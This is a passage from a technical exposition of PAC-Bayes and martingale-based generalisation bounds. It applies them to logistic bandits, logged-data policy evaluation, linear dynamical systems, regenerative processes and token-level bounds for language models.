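Apart from constants, this result has a log(1/δ) term in place of the B log(1/δ) in the previous best result for the logistic model. With B = 10 and log(1/δ) = 3, the term falls from 30 nats to 3. Older sets that covered all generalised linear models included a worst-case curvature factor of order e^B, which is about 22,000 when B = 10. Unlike a PAC-Bayes risk bound, the new set requires the model to be correct, because the martingale property fails if no w* describes the rewards.

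Lee and colleagues tested their method on logistic bandits with two features, 20 randomly drawn actions per round and 10,000 rounds, running ten repetitions for each of B = 4, 6, 8 and 10. Their algorithm and two of the five competing algorithms had lower regret than the other three, and theirs appeared to do best at B = 8 and 10. A smaller final confidence set didn't guarantee lower regret, since one competing algorithm ended with a much smaller set than a simplified, ellipsoidal version of their method but had much higher regret. They leave the reason as an open question.

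### Learning from logged decisions

The posterior was a tool in a proof in these two examples, but in other bandit problems it describes what the learner will do. Let each hypothesis h be a policy that picks action a with probability h(a). Suppose an existing system logged its data by choosing action a_i with probability b_i(a_i) and receiving reward r_i. The weighted reward r_i · h(a_i)/b_i(a_i) then has conditional mean equal to the expected reward of h, so the sum of the differences from that mean is a martingale, even if the system kept learning while it logged the data.

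Large weights loosen the bound. If the system chose every action with probability at least ε, the weighted reward lies between 0 and 1/ε, and Hoeffding's lemma gives the compensator λ²/(8ε²). With ε = 0.1, the slack in the running case rises from 0.063 to 0.63. Getting back to 0.063 would take 100 times as many records.

*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) compared the existing bounds of this type, and the algorithms they motivate, in experiments. For logged data, some guarantees on the expected reward were surprisingly tight, especially with priors that depended on part of the data. Directly optimising a bound produced randomised neural network policies with competitive rewards and nonvacuous guarantees. When the algorithms had to learn while acting, all the regret bounds were loose, and the algorithms did noticeably worse than the best alternatives.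 Flynn and colleagues attribute this to loose upper limits on the variance of the weighted rewards.

Their unifying theorem uses an exponential-moment condition at a fixed number of rounds, for which Markov's inequality suffices. They point out that time-uniform bounds would help with regret, because one can add up the bounds for the individual rounds.

*Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits* (Gouverneur, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2025) also uses a fixed sample size and chooses λ by sorting outcomes by their divergence, as Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues did for general tails. In the running case with ε = 0.1, its two-sided slack is 0.97, compared with 0.75 for the earlier ten-value grid, rescaled to the larger range and used in both directions. With a fixed λ, the same weighted rewards also form a supermartingale, so replacing Markov's inequality with Ville's would make the bound hold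 as more data are logged.

### Systems that generate their own inputs

In a linear dynamical system, the state x_t equals A*x_{t−1} plus noise, where A* is an unknown matrix. In *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Huang and Michailidis (2026) want to estimate A* from a short record, using a prior learned from related systems. Each matrix A is a hypothesis, and its loss is its squared one-step prediction error, up to scaling and a constant. The supermartingale is the exponential of λ times the summed difference between expected and observed loss, with compensator λ²v/2 per step.

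Huang and Michailidis's bound holds at one horizon T chosen in advance, which requires only Markov's inequality. Ville's inequality would extend it to every horizon, but two steps need repair first. They assume that a single number v works for every matrix A. The loss difference contains the noise multiplied by (A* − A)x_{t−1}, which can be arbitrarily large as A varies. Their Gaussian prior gives weight to all matrices, so no finite v can work. A compensator that depends on A avoids this problem. Squared errors are nonnegative, so the earlier second-moment compensator applies if the noise has a finite fourth moment. They also let λ depend on the posterior's divergence, which the theorem doesn't allow. Using a grid of λ values would fix that.

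For a new system, they fit the posterior on the first part of the record and test it on the rest. Their bound for the second part includes the divergence of that posterior from the learned prior. This term is unnecessary. The posterior is fixed before the second part begins, so the restarted supermartingale can use that posterior as its prior, which makes the divergence zero. The term therefore can't explain why a good learned prior helps. The supermartingale can also restart at a stopping time, for instance when the estimate of A* has settled.

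### Counting cycles instead of observations

Other systems have dependence that is hard to model but periodically start afresh, as a queue does whenever it empties. Observations within a busy period depend on one another, but separate periods are independent. *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence* (Banerjee and Alquier, 2026) treats each cycle between restarts as one observation.

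Let Δ_j be the length of cycle j and L_j(h) the total loss of h during it. If R(h) is the long-run average loss, then Δ_jR(h) − L_j(h) has mean zero and is at most Δ_j in size. To handle very long cycles, they fix a cutoff u and let Y_j(h) equal this difference if Δ_j ≤ u and zero otherwise. Dropping the long cycles can raise the mean of Y_j(h) to at most β(u), the expected value of Δ_j counted only when it exceeds u. For any positive s < 1/u, the product

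N_m(h) = ∏_{j≤m} (1 + sY_j(h)) / (1 + sβ(u))

is therefore a supermartingale in the number of cycles m.

However, the analyst has a fixed number of observations, n, and a random number of cycles. Banerjee and Alquier evaluate the supermartingale at the first cycle that ends after observation n. The index of that cycle is a stopping time and at most n + 1, so the stopped process still has mean at most 1. They average over the prior, apply Markov's inequality once and then remove the unfinished cycle. Because the bound on the mean holds at this random number of cycles, they obtain a bound at a fixed number of observations. With s and u fixed, Ville's inequality would give a bound for all n at once.

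One term in the bound, β(u), depends on the unknown distribution of cycle lengths. It is the same for every hypothesis, so the analyst can compute the Gibbs posterior without it, but needs an upper limit on it to get a numerical guarantee. The term is zero if no cycle can be longer than u. Even then, the constants are large. If the running case consists of 100 cycles of exactly ten observations, the slack is 0.47 with the best s, while Hoeffding's lemma applied to the 100 cycle averages gives 0.20. The rate, however, is the best possible under the bound's assumptions. With a mean cycle length of m, the unavoidable error is of order √(m/n), as if there were only n/m independent observations.

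### Tokens as observations

A language model's training text is also a sequence, made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) that each depend on the ones before. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) proposed treating tokens as the data points, which gives a far larger sample than counting documents. A martingale argument then compares each token's loss with its expected loss given the preceding text. This bounds the average expected loss over the contexts in the training text, which can differ from the loss on new documents.

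*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) combines a new martingale inequality with a union bound over models, weighted by a prior that favours models that compress well. If no model's code is the beginning of another's, a model with a b-bit code can have prior weight 2^−b, which adds b log 2 nats to the complexity term. A PAC-Bayes argument would give the same term for any single hypothesis.

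A rough calculation shows why compression alone isn't enough. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* considers models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, whatever their size. At four bits per parameter, the complexity term is 4 log 2/20, or 0.14 nats per token, and Hoeffding's formula gives a slack of about 26% of the loss range for a model of any size. The paper obtains a gap that shrinks with size from two empirical trends: larger models store less information per parameter, and their loss varies less from token to token. The bound benefits from the second trend only if the martingale inequality accounts for the variance.

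A developer who wants to stop training when the certificate is good enough needs a time-uniform certificate. Applying Ville's inequality to each model in the weighted union bound would provide one without adding to the compression term. A certificate for a finished training run doesn't have to be time-uniform, because the number of tokens is known in advance.
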